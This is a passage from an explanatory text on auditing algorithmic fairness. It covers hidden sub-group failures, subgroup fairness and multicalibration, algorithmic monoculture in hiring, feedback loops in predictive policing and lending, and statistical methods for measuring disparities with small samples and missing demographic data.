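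A sub-group's errors can also be too few to measure. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. At a threshold that some police forces have used, three volunteers set off seven false alerts. The published rates imply that five of these came from one Black woman, who walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory classed the software as equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At a lower threshold there were 21 false alerts, and the rate was 2.67% for Black women and 0.52% overall. That difference was significant, and the laboratory classed the software as not equitable for a watchlist of 18,000 people. The "equitable" result at the higher threshold may therefore mean only that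 the test was too small to detect a difference.

### Sub-groups that nobody has labelled

The face recognition testers knew each volunteer's sex and ethnicity, but sometimes a model fails people who share something that nobody recorded. For example, a model that reads medical scans may be scored on the label "lung cancer", which covers several kinds of tumour that look different. The model can detect the common kinds well and a rare one badly, and still have a good score for lung cancer as a whole. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

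One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays came from patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets out trapped air. The researchers measured how reliably the model ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one without, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to look for the tube, so it worked worse for untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

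Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such sub-groups. Experts can list the important variants of a disease in advance and label the test images accordingly, which is slow and finds only what the experts think of. Reviewers can look for what the model's mistakes have in common. Software can cluster images that the model represents similarly and compare error rates between clusters.

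*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out a weakness of automatic clustering. Training teaches a model to ignore details that seem irrelevant to its task, such as slight differences in how a machine took the image. If one of those details causes the errors, the model's own clusters may not separate the affected patients from the rest.

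A hidden sub-group can also overlap with a demographic one. Suppose a model fails on images from one hospital's older scanner, and most of that hospital's patients belong to an ethnic minority. A comparison by ethnicity would show a smaller gap than a comparison by scanner, and the developer might then look for the cause in the patients' bodies. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that most methods for protecting badly served groups assume the developer already knows which groups to protect.

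### Searching for an unfairly treated sub-group

When the relevant characteristics are on record, an auditor could in principle check every combination of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If a sub-group's description can require, exclude or ignore each characteristic, ten yes-or-no characteristics give 59,049 possible descriptions, and 20 give about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues proposed a standard called subgroup fairness for this situation. The auditor chooses a family of sub-groups, such as all combinations of the protected characteristics, and a tolerance γ. A system passes if, for every sub-group g in the family,

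(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ.

In the coloured example, blue women make up a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second version of the standard uses false positive rates instead of selection rates and counts only people without the predicted trait.

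Multiplying by the sub-group's size keeps every system from failing because of tiny sub-groups, whose rates are mostly noise. It also makes the standard lenient about harm to small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a system that selects half the population could reject every member of a sub-group that makes up 1% of it and still pass, because the sub-group's size times the gap in selection rates is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The screening tool that selected 20% of group A and 14% of group B would also pass. B made up a fifth of the applicants, and its rate was 4.8 percentage points below the overall rate of 18.8%, so the result is 0.2 × 0.048, or just under 0.01.

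Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is essentially the same problem as predicting the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict who was approved using only each person's sex and colour. In the example with colours, a rule based on sex alone is right half the time, no better than chance. The rule "rejected if blue and a woman, otherwise approved" is right 75% of the time and identifies one of the two excluded sub-groups.

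Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every prediction problem of this kind in a reasonable time, even for simple families of sub-groups. But ordinary machine learning methods often work well on real data, so an auditor can use them for the search. If the search finds a sub-group that seems badly treated, the auditor can check by counting, but the search may also miss such sub-groups.

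Kearns and colleagues also built the search into training, as a game between a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner trains a model to make as few errors as possible.
2. The Auditor searches for the sub-group with the largest violation.
3. The Learner trains again, with a higher penalty for errors that add to that violation.
4. They repeat this many times, and the final system picks at random among the models from the different rounds.

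They proved that one version of this procedure gets close to the most accurate system that meets the standard, if both players can solve their prediction problems. They tried a simpler version on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected characteristics, and found it could roughly equalise false positive rates across a very large family of sub-groups while still making useful predictions. A drawback of the random choice is that two identical applicants can get different answers. Another weakness, which the standard shares with individual fairness, is that a system that rejects everyone meets it perfectly.

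### Correcting scores with multicalibration

A related method corrects scores instead of equalising decisions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, extended calibration within groups to a large collection of overlapping sub-groups. Scores are multicalibrated if, for every sub-group S in the collection and every score v,

|P(outcome | score = v, member of S) − v| ≤ α,

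where α is a small tolerance.

Suppose a hiring tool gives each of 400 applicants a 50% chance of doing the job well. The applicants are 100 blue men, 100 blue women, 100 green men and 100 green women. 70 of the blue men and 70 of the green women would do the job well, but only 30 of the blue women and 30 of the green men would. The score is right on average for men, women, blue people and green people, because half of each group would do well, but it is 20 points too low for blue men and green women and 20 points too high for blue women and green men.

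The correction works in a loop:

1. Group people who have nearly the same score.
2. Search for a sub-group in which people with that score do better or worse than it predicts by more than α.
3. Shift those people's scores by the difference. Blue women's scores, for instance, fall from 50% to 30%.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing more.

Correcting one sub-group's scores can make the scores of an overlapping sub-group less accurate, so the loop may return to the same people several times. The loop must still end, because each correction reduces the average squared difference between scores and outcomes, which cannot fall below zero. Correcting blue women's scores reduces it by 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. If every correction involves at least 1% of the population and a gap of at least five points, there can be at most 40,000 corrections. The search in step 2 takes the most computation, since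 in the worst case it is as hard as the search for an unfairly treated sub-group.

Developers also have to apply the corrections to new people. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* did this in its experiments by saving the corrections as a list and applying them to each new score in the original order. This makes the final model more complex than the one the developer started with, but *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the corrections need not make it less accurate overall.

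More accurate scores can increase a disparity. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50%, the uncorrected tool selects all 400 applicants. The corrected tool selects all the blue men and green women and nobody else, as in the first table, and rejects 60 people who would have done the job well. The employer could defend this as the best use of the information it has, but those 60 people could reply that it should look for better information.

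Multicalibration also depends on the label. The health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost, and correcting those predictions, even for smaller and smaller sub-groups, would not have made it measure illness.

An employer that wants similar selection rates as well as accurate scores needs a further step. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that the best decision rule can be fairly simple even when groups overlap. The rule adjusts each person's threshold using one number for each listed group she belongs to. If the list contains only the two sexes and the two colours, equalising their selection rates can still result in no blue women being selected, so the list has to include the combinations too.

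### When multicalibration helps in practice

The loop is not always worth running. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested it on images, text and tables of personal data in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for sub-groups too, and the loop added little. It helped more with poorly calibrated models and with some large image and language models.

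One reason is that developers usually have to hold back some examples from training so the loop can use them to find corrections, which can make the original model worse. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes benchmarks on which developers got better results for sub-groups by using ordinary calibration methods than by reserving data for the loop. One such method, isotonic regression, applies a single rising curve to everyone's scores, regardless of group.

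*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* also offers a theoretical reason, arguing that a large enough network, trained well enough, will already have made any correction that a smaller network could find. Real training may fall short of this, particularly for sub-groups with few examples. It is therefore sensible to measure calibration for the sub-groups of interest on fresh data first, and to run the loop only if they are miscalibrated.

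### Deciding which sub-groups matter

No imperfect system can treat every possible sub-group equally well. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people whom the system misjudged themselves form a sub-group, with an error rate of 100%. Calling the system unfair to that sub-group only says that it makes mistakes. An auditor can exclude such cases by considering only sub-groups that someone could have described before seeing the decisions. That still leaves far too many sub-groups, such as people who live in flats and have surnames beginning with M.

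Making the sub-groups smaller does not solve the problem either. If each sub-group contains one person, the standard becomes a kind of individual fairness, and an auditor cannot estimate a person's error rate from a single decision without strong assumptions about what the right decision was.

Many testers choose groups by size. The National Physical Laboratory reported results for Asian, Black and White people because these are the largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records, which makes differences between them the most relevant to policing. This is reasonable, since an error that affects more people does more total harm. But the laboratory reported no separate results for the 24 volunteers in the category "Mixed and Other", even though a wrongful arrest is just as serious for someone from a small ethnic group.

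A developer can instead train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst, regardless of size. *Beyond Metadata* describes a standard method for this, called GroupDRO, which still requires someone to list the groups. If no model can predict well for one of them, the method may also make predictions worse for everyone else without helping that group much.

The philosophical accounts of discrimination narrow the choice of groups in different ways. If a group must be socially salient, Black women count, but people who live in flats and have surnames beginning with M do not. Hellman's account directs attention to sub-groups whose members have already suffered an injustice that the model might compound. Lippert-Rasmussen's gives extra weight to people who are badly off, whatever group they belong to.

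Patients without a chest drain are not a socially salient group, and the model's failure on them need not result from past injustice. But a missed collapsed lung can kill, so the model should be fixed whether or not the failure is discrimination. A developer who checks only the groups listed in discrimination law would not find this failure.

It therefore makes sense to run a wide automated search for sub-groups with worse results, and then have people check whether each gap appears again in new data, how badly it harms those affected, and whether the same people are likely to lose out elsewhere. The search can only combine characteristics that somebody decided to record. If a bank records its customers' age and sex but not their disabilities, it can search every combination in its data without discovering that its model works badly for deaf women.

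## How disparities spread across decision-makers and over time

An audit of one hiring tool can show how often it rejects people from each group, but not whether the people it rejects get interviews elsewhere or how this year's decisions will change next year's data.

### Ten employers and one applicant

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects her with probability one half. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they all make the same decision about her, so the chance is one half. Each employer rejects half its applicants in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records. Researchers call the use of one model by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose it all to one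 disease.

Most real cases fall between fully independent and identical decisions, because employers with separate models still read the same application. Suppose half of all applicants face a 20% chance of rejection at each of ten employers and the other half face an 80% chance. Each employer still rejects half its applicants, but all ten reject the same 5.4% of applicants, or about 1 in 19. The overlap is not an error if those applicants are unsuited to the work.

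The same arithmetic applies to groups. The screening tool in the earlier example selected 20% of group A and 14% of group B. With ten employers, the outcome depends on whether they share a tool and whether their tools favour the same group:

| Tools the ten employers use | Share of A rejected by all ten | Share of B rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One shared tool that selects 20% of A and 14% of B | 80% | 86% |
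| Ten independent tools, all with those rates | 11% | 22% |
| Ten independent tools, five with those rates and five with the rates reversed | 15% | 15% |

When employers use separate tools, far more people get at least one interview. But if all the tools favour group A, members of group B are still twice as likely to get none. The disparity disappears only when different tools favour different groups.

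Human employers differ in how much they discriminate. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant rejected by one of those firms may therefore do better at another. A shared tool would remove that variation, which would help if the tool were less biased than the worst firms and hurt otherwise.

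### People whom every system fails

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure how far different systems fail the same people:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

If three systems each fail 20% of people independently, 0.8% of people (0.2³) will be failed by all three. If the actual share is 4%, H is 4% / 0.8%, or 5.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise H by training models on German credit records and US census data. Some models learned from the same examples, and others from separate samples of the same data. Sharing examples generally raised H, even though the models' error rates barely changed. Building on the same general-purpose model, known as a foundation model, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models built on the same foundation model overlapped less in their failures than models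 trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept models built on it from learning quirks of the small dataset.

In the census tests, H was clearly above 1 for individuals but close to 1 for racial groups. For example, if two equally large groups have failure rates of 18% and 22% under each of three systems, the group version of H is the average of 0.18³ and 0.22³, divided by 0.2³, which is only 1.03. It would be the same even if the three systems failed exactly the same people, so an auditor who compares only racial groups could miss the people whom every system fails.

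*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems rather than laboratory models, using the answers that systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave on eleven standard test datasets. In one test of recognising spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent.

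Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative became more accurate on one dataset. It corrected 78 errors on texts that both rival tools also misjudged, but it made 78 new errors on other such texts. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, examples that every other system got wrong made up 27% of those the improved system could have corrected, but only about 10% of the gains.

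One study compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. Both models failed on the same image more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by 8.2 percentage points, for the darkest skin, but 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did, but the overlap was similar for every skin tone. Replacing doctors with models could therefore make a second opinion more useful on average while leaving it least useful for patients with dark skin.

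Some examples are harder than others, which explains part of the overlap. Toups and colleagues could not test how much of it came from shared data or components, because the companies disclose too little about their systems. The systems were real products, but they were not tested on real customers, so the results do not show how many people are failed by every available product in daily life.

### Correlated errors among language models

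Employers that buy from different AI companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and others (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

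Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for 30 real job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%. It rose slightly when the models all came from one company, or when only the newest model from each company was used. It rose much more when every employer used the same model.

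Some of that 20% were probably poor candidates for the job, so the figure is not a count of mistakes. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. If more accurate models continue to make more similar errors, the models employers use in late 2026 may agree even more. They may also share biases, since most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit were biased in the same direction.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

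Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that calculations like the one with ten employers leave out competition for jobs. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share a model. An applicant the first employer ranks second may be the next employer's first choice, because the person ranked above her has already taken a job. Separate models seem to exclude fewer people only if every employer hires anyone above a fixed score, which would mean there are more jobs when models differ.

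In one example, three applicants, Ann, Ben and Cal, compete for two jobs. One shared model can rank them in six ways, and Cal gets no job in two of them. Two separate models can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and Cal gets no job in 12 of them, so his chance of missing out is one third either way.

This is a good objection to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it applies less to decisions without a fixed number of places. A bank can often lend to one more good borrower, and diagnosing one patient correctly does not stop another from being diagnosed correctly. Interviews are somewhere in between.

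Even with a fixed number of jobs, monoculture could change which groups get them. Hedden and Raghavan show that it can raise or lower the risk of a whole group being shut out. If every available model ranks one group or another at the bottom, sharing a model guarantees that a group is shut out, while a mixture might leave each group some jobs. If no model is that biased, a shared model cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture can by chance. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses the same model.

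Another possible benefit of monoculture is that it reduces the advantage of people with the time and money to apply widely. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all the employers used one model. When employers chose at random, sending 30 multiplied that chance by about seven.

Employers themselves can lose from sharing a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate shared algorithm. In a simplified version, there is one outstanding applicant. Each recruiter ranks her first half the time and last otherwise, and the two recruiters' errors are independent. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and last otherwise.

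| | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Firm 2's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 a recruiter | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it. When both use it, the second firm makes no independent assessment of applicants the first has overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off in this way.

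The loss may be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on it in a related model of hiring and concludes that, in that model, monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers found the best applicants most reliably with the newest language models, because the models' greater accuracy outweighed the effect of their more similar errors. These results all come from theory or simulation, and none measures a real labour market before and after employers adopted a shared tool.

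### When exclusion at scale is wrong

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher at Northeastern University, and Deborah Hellman published a moral argument about such exclusion in 2022. They begin with a single employer that uses an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but in their view it does not by itself wrong the people it excludes, because an employer does not owe applicants an efficient hiring process.

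Their conclusion changes if one model applies the rule for most employers. Someone in ordinary shoelaces is then shut out of much of working life, and a harm that serious needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that predicts good work may not have enough if the exclusion is wide and the opportunity important. The people excluded need not belong to a protected group, and the model may pass every standard test of fairness between groups.

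Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform across decision-makers rather than remove every arbitrary rule. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Suppose one model misses a good applicant, Juan, and another misses Alice. If each of ten employers picks one of the two models at random, instead of all using the first, the chance that all ten reject Juan falls from 100% to 1 in 1,024, with no loss of accuracy.

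Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screening stage does little for someone who still doesn't get a job. They also doubt that fairness requires spreading chances around, since some applicants have a better claim to the job than others. That is reasonable where the ranking reflects merit, but it doesn't apply to Juan, who is as good as the people who got interviews.

They also consider whether monoculture would keep the same people out of work year after year. They think a decent algorithm would avoid this by taking account of recent job performance and new qualifications. But someone who has been out of work for a year has no recent job performance, so one rejection can make the next more likely.

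### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive-policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then record more crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime happened in. Every day someone draws a ball and sends the only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

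Suppose a visit to the North turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to the South 11%. If s is the share of patrols that go to the South, its expected share of new records is

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s)).

Whenever both areas get some patrols, the South's share of new records is larger than its share of patrols. With equal patrols, 52.4% of new records come from the South, which matches its true share of crime. But if the South then gets 52.4% of patrols, 54.8% of new records come from there, and its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that the South eventually gets all the patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols instead settles at a level that depends on chance in the early records.

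Patrols can take a very long time to shift to the South. If the crime rate is 10% in the North and 11% in the South, and both start with the same number of records, the North's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before the South got two-thirds of the patrols. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records so that each new one counts for more.

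Reports from residents slow the process because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. In the model, they stop it completely only if the software ignores what officers find. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping only some of the officers' discoveries. If the South gets 90% of patrols, the software keeps 10% of the crimes officers find there and 90% of those they find in the North. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols, so new records arrive in the true ratio of 11 to 10.

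They tested this with records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use there. If patrols were split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of them. The urn model sent every patrol there when it used only officers' discoveries, but about the right share after the correction. They also ran the prediction method of PredPol, a commercial product, for 300 simulated years. Its predictions fluctuated wildly without the correction but stayed near the right level with it.

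The patrols and crimes were simulated, so the experiment does not show that a police force using PredPol produced such a loop. The correction also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search more people per patrol in a Black neighbourhood than in a white one, the corrected data will still overstate crime in the Black neighbourhood.

Employers and banks face a similar problem, because they see only how the people they accept turn out. An employer that rejects everyone with a career break will never collect evidence that some of them would have done well. It would get that evidence by interviewing, and sometimes hiring, a few such applicants despite their scores.

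### Lending rules that lower later scores

A rule meant to help a group can also have delayed effects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that must approve the same share of applicants from two groups. Borrowers who repay raise their credit scores, and those who default lower them. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

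where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is their chance of getting a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change for those who get one.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. In group B, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 70% chance and 50% have a 50% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +35, +5 and −25 points, respectively. The bank makes money only on borrowers with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and it lends to the safest applicants first.

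| Share of B approved | Average change in B's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable for the bank) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

Approving group B for loans at the same rate as group A helps B if that rate is 50%, but lowers B's average score if it is 90%. This drop is most likely when B is small, because the bank then loses less by making bad loans to B than by refusing good ones to A.

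Liu and colleagues also examined a rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay. It sometimes avoids the harm, but it can also leave the disadvantaged group with fewer loans than the group would get without a fairness rule. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

Simulations with US credit scores from 2003 matched the theory, but no bank applied the rules to real customers. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refused loan has no effect. Longer simulations can give different results. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which also used credit-score data, equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off.

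Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead choose the approval rate that most improves the group's credit scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that rate would be 50%, if the bank could afford it. The lender would need good predictions of how loans affect borrowers, and credit scores leave out much of a loan's effect on a borrower's life.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

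Coate and Loury (1992), in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled a loop that works through people's choices about training. An employer cannot see who has trained for a skilled job, so it relies on an imperfect test and on what it believes about each group. Suppose the test gives these results:

| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
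| High | 25% | 5% |
| Middle | 55% | 15% |
| Low | 20% | 80% |

The employer hires anyone it considers at least 50% likely to be trained. It believes that 60% of group A have trained, so it estimates that someone from A with a middle result is 85% likely to be trained, and hires them. Training therefore raises an A worker's chance of a job from 20% to 80%. If the job is worth $10,000, that increase is worth $6,000, so everyone who can train for less than that does. If training costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, 60% of A will train, as the employer believed.

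The employer believes that only 20% of group B have trained. Someone from B with a middle result is therefore 48% likely to be trained, so the employer hires only those with high results. Training raises a B worker's chance of being hired from 5% to 25%, which is worth $2,000, and 20% of B train. The employer's belief is again correct, although the two groups have the same abilities and costs. A model fitted to these records would be accurate for both groups and would keep the loop going.

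A rule requiring equal hiring rates can break the loop. If the employer keeps hiring 56% of A, it must hire some people from B with low results to match that rate. In this example, the share of B who train would rise to 39%, then 47%, and gradually approach 60%, after which the rule would no longer be needed. But Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can also leave employers correctly seeing equally able groups as unequally productive. This can happen if employers lower the standard for B so far that training has little effect on whether someone from B gets hired.

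Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) tested affirmative action in laboratory experiments where people played firms and workers. Subsidies for hiring from the disadvantaged group almost eliminated discrimination, but once most of the subsidies ended, discrimination returned to its original level. The effects of long-running subsidies lasted somewhat longer. The researchers attribute the relapse partly to beliefs that were slow to change. An employer's software could have the same problem if it still learned from records made before the policy began.

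## Measuring disparities with missing data and small samples

To measure a disparity, an auditor needs the outcome of each decision, the group each person belongs to, a comparison population, and enough cases to tell a real gap from chance. Many audits lack at least one of these. Audits of error rates in hiring usually lack data on how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

The choice of comparison population can change the result even when the records are complete. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B start an online application. Everyone in A finishes, but a long personality test leads half of B's applicants to give up. The tool then selects 20% of those who finish in each group, or 160 people from A and 20 from B. An auditor who compares only the people who finished will find no gap, while one who includes everyone who started will find selection rates of 20%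 for A and 10% for B.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a tool selects 16% of a sub-group and 20% of everyone else. Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that is only luck. They also want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people they need from the sub-group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/k] / (p − q)²,

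where q is the sub-group's selection rate, p is everyone else's, and k is the number of other applicants for each member of the sub-group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the sub-group makes up 2% of applicants, k is 49 and

n = 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.0033) / 0.0016 ≈ 675.

Finding 675 members of the sub-group takes about 33,750 applicants. The total depends heavily on the size of the gap and on the sub-group's share of applicants:

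| Sub-group's share of applicants | Selection rates | Members needed | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% and 16% | 1,440 | 2,900 |
| 2% | 20% and 12% | 133 | 6,700 |
| 2% | 20% and 16% | 675 | 33,750 |
| 2% | 20% and 18% | 2,960 | 148,000 |

An employer with 1,000 applicants a year would need almost 34 years of data to detect the gap between selection rates of 20% and 16%. In any one year it would see about 20 members of the sub-group, select three or four of them, and have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the gap. Reporting a range is therefore more informative than reporting "no significant difference". For example, if the tool selected three of the 20, the sub-group's underlying selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

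### Testing hundreds of sub-groups

An auditor who searches for badly served sub-groups may also find gaps that are not real. Six characteristics with three values each divide the applicants into 3⁶, or 729, sub-groups. If the tool treats them all alike and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level, about 36 will appear to show a gap by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A gap then counts only if chance alone would produce one that large less than about once in 14,600 times. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. For the sub-group that makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor would need about 2,000 members instead of 675, which means about 100,000 applicants in total.

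The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the reported sub-groups, say to 10%. The auditor calculates a p-value for each sub-group, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor then ranks the sub-groups from the lowest p-value to the highest, finds the last one whose p-value is no more than its rank × 0.10/729, and reports that sub-group and all those ranked before it. If the 30th is the last to pass, with a p-value below 0.0041, the auditor reports 30 sub-groups and should expect about three of them to be false alarms.

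With enough data, the auditor can also retest the suspicious sub-groups on new applicants. Only about two of the 36 false alarms would be flagged again at the 5% level. The second test would also miss some real gaps. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

Another approach, called partial pooling, is to stop treating each sub-group as a separate problem. The auditor estimates a sub-group's selection rate as a mixture of its own observed rate and the overall rate:

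estimate = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here τ measures how much the true rates vary between sub-groups, and σ²/n measures how much chance affects the observed rate of a sub-group with n members. Suppose the overall rate is 20%, τ is three percentage points and σ² is 0.16. If the tool selected 2 of a sub-group's 20 members, w is about 0.1 and the estimate is 19%. If it selected 100 of 1,000, w is about 0.85 and the estimate is 11.5%. The observed rate is 10% in both cases, but the smaller sub-group provides much weaker evidence that the tool treats it differently.

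Partial pooling prevents most of the false alarms that come from tiny sub-groups, but it also makes a small sub-group that really does fare badly look nearly normal. More elaborate versions pull the estimate for a group such as Black women towards what the rates for women and for Black people would predict, which can hide harm that affects only Black women. An auditor should therefore publish the uncertainty along with the estimate. For the sub-group with 20 members, the plausible range is still about 13% to 25%.

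### Applicants who do not state their group

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. An auditor can leave them out, but this is safe only if they resemble the people who answered. Alternatively, the auditor can calculate how much they might change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

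Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, made this calculation for hiring-tool audits published under a New York City law. Of the 116 audits they found, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, a common warning level in US employment law. That is the worst case, in which all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

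### Inferring race from a name and an address

When an organisation has no record of people's race, auditors in the United States often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and someone with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black people and 0.01% of its white people. The odds that this person is Black are (40 × 0.03) to (60 × 0.01), or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

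The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to support a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why this can happen.

Guessing people's groups from where they live can exaggerate a disparity. For example, suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everybody in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' groups, and assigns each applicant to the more common group in their neighbourhood, will count everyone in the richer neighbourhood as A and everyone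 in the poorer one as B. The auditor will then estimate a gap of 100 percentage points, when the real gap is 40.

The auditor could instead count each person in the richer neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B. This weighting gives the right answer for this lender, but it can fail if a lender treats neighbours from different groups differently. A second lender favours B, approving 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one. A third favours A, approving 80% of A and 70% of B in the richer neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the poorer one.

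| | True gap in A's favour | Estimate from the likelier group | Estimate from weighting | Gaps consistent with the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
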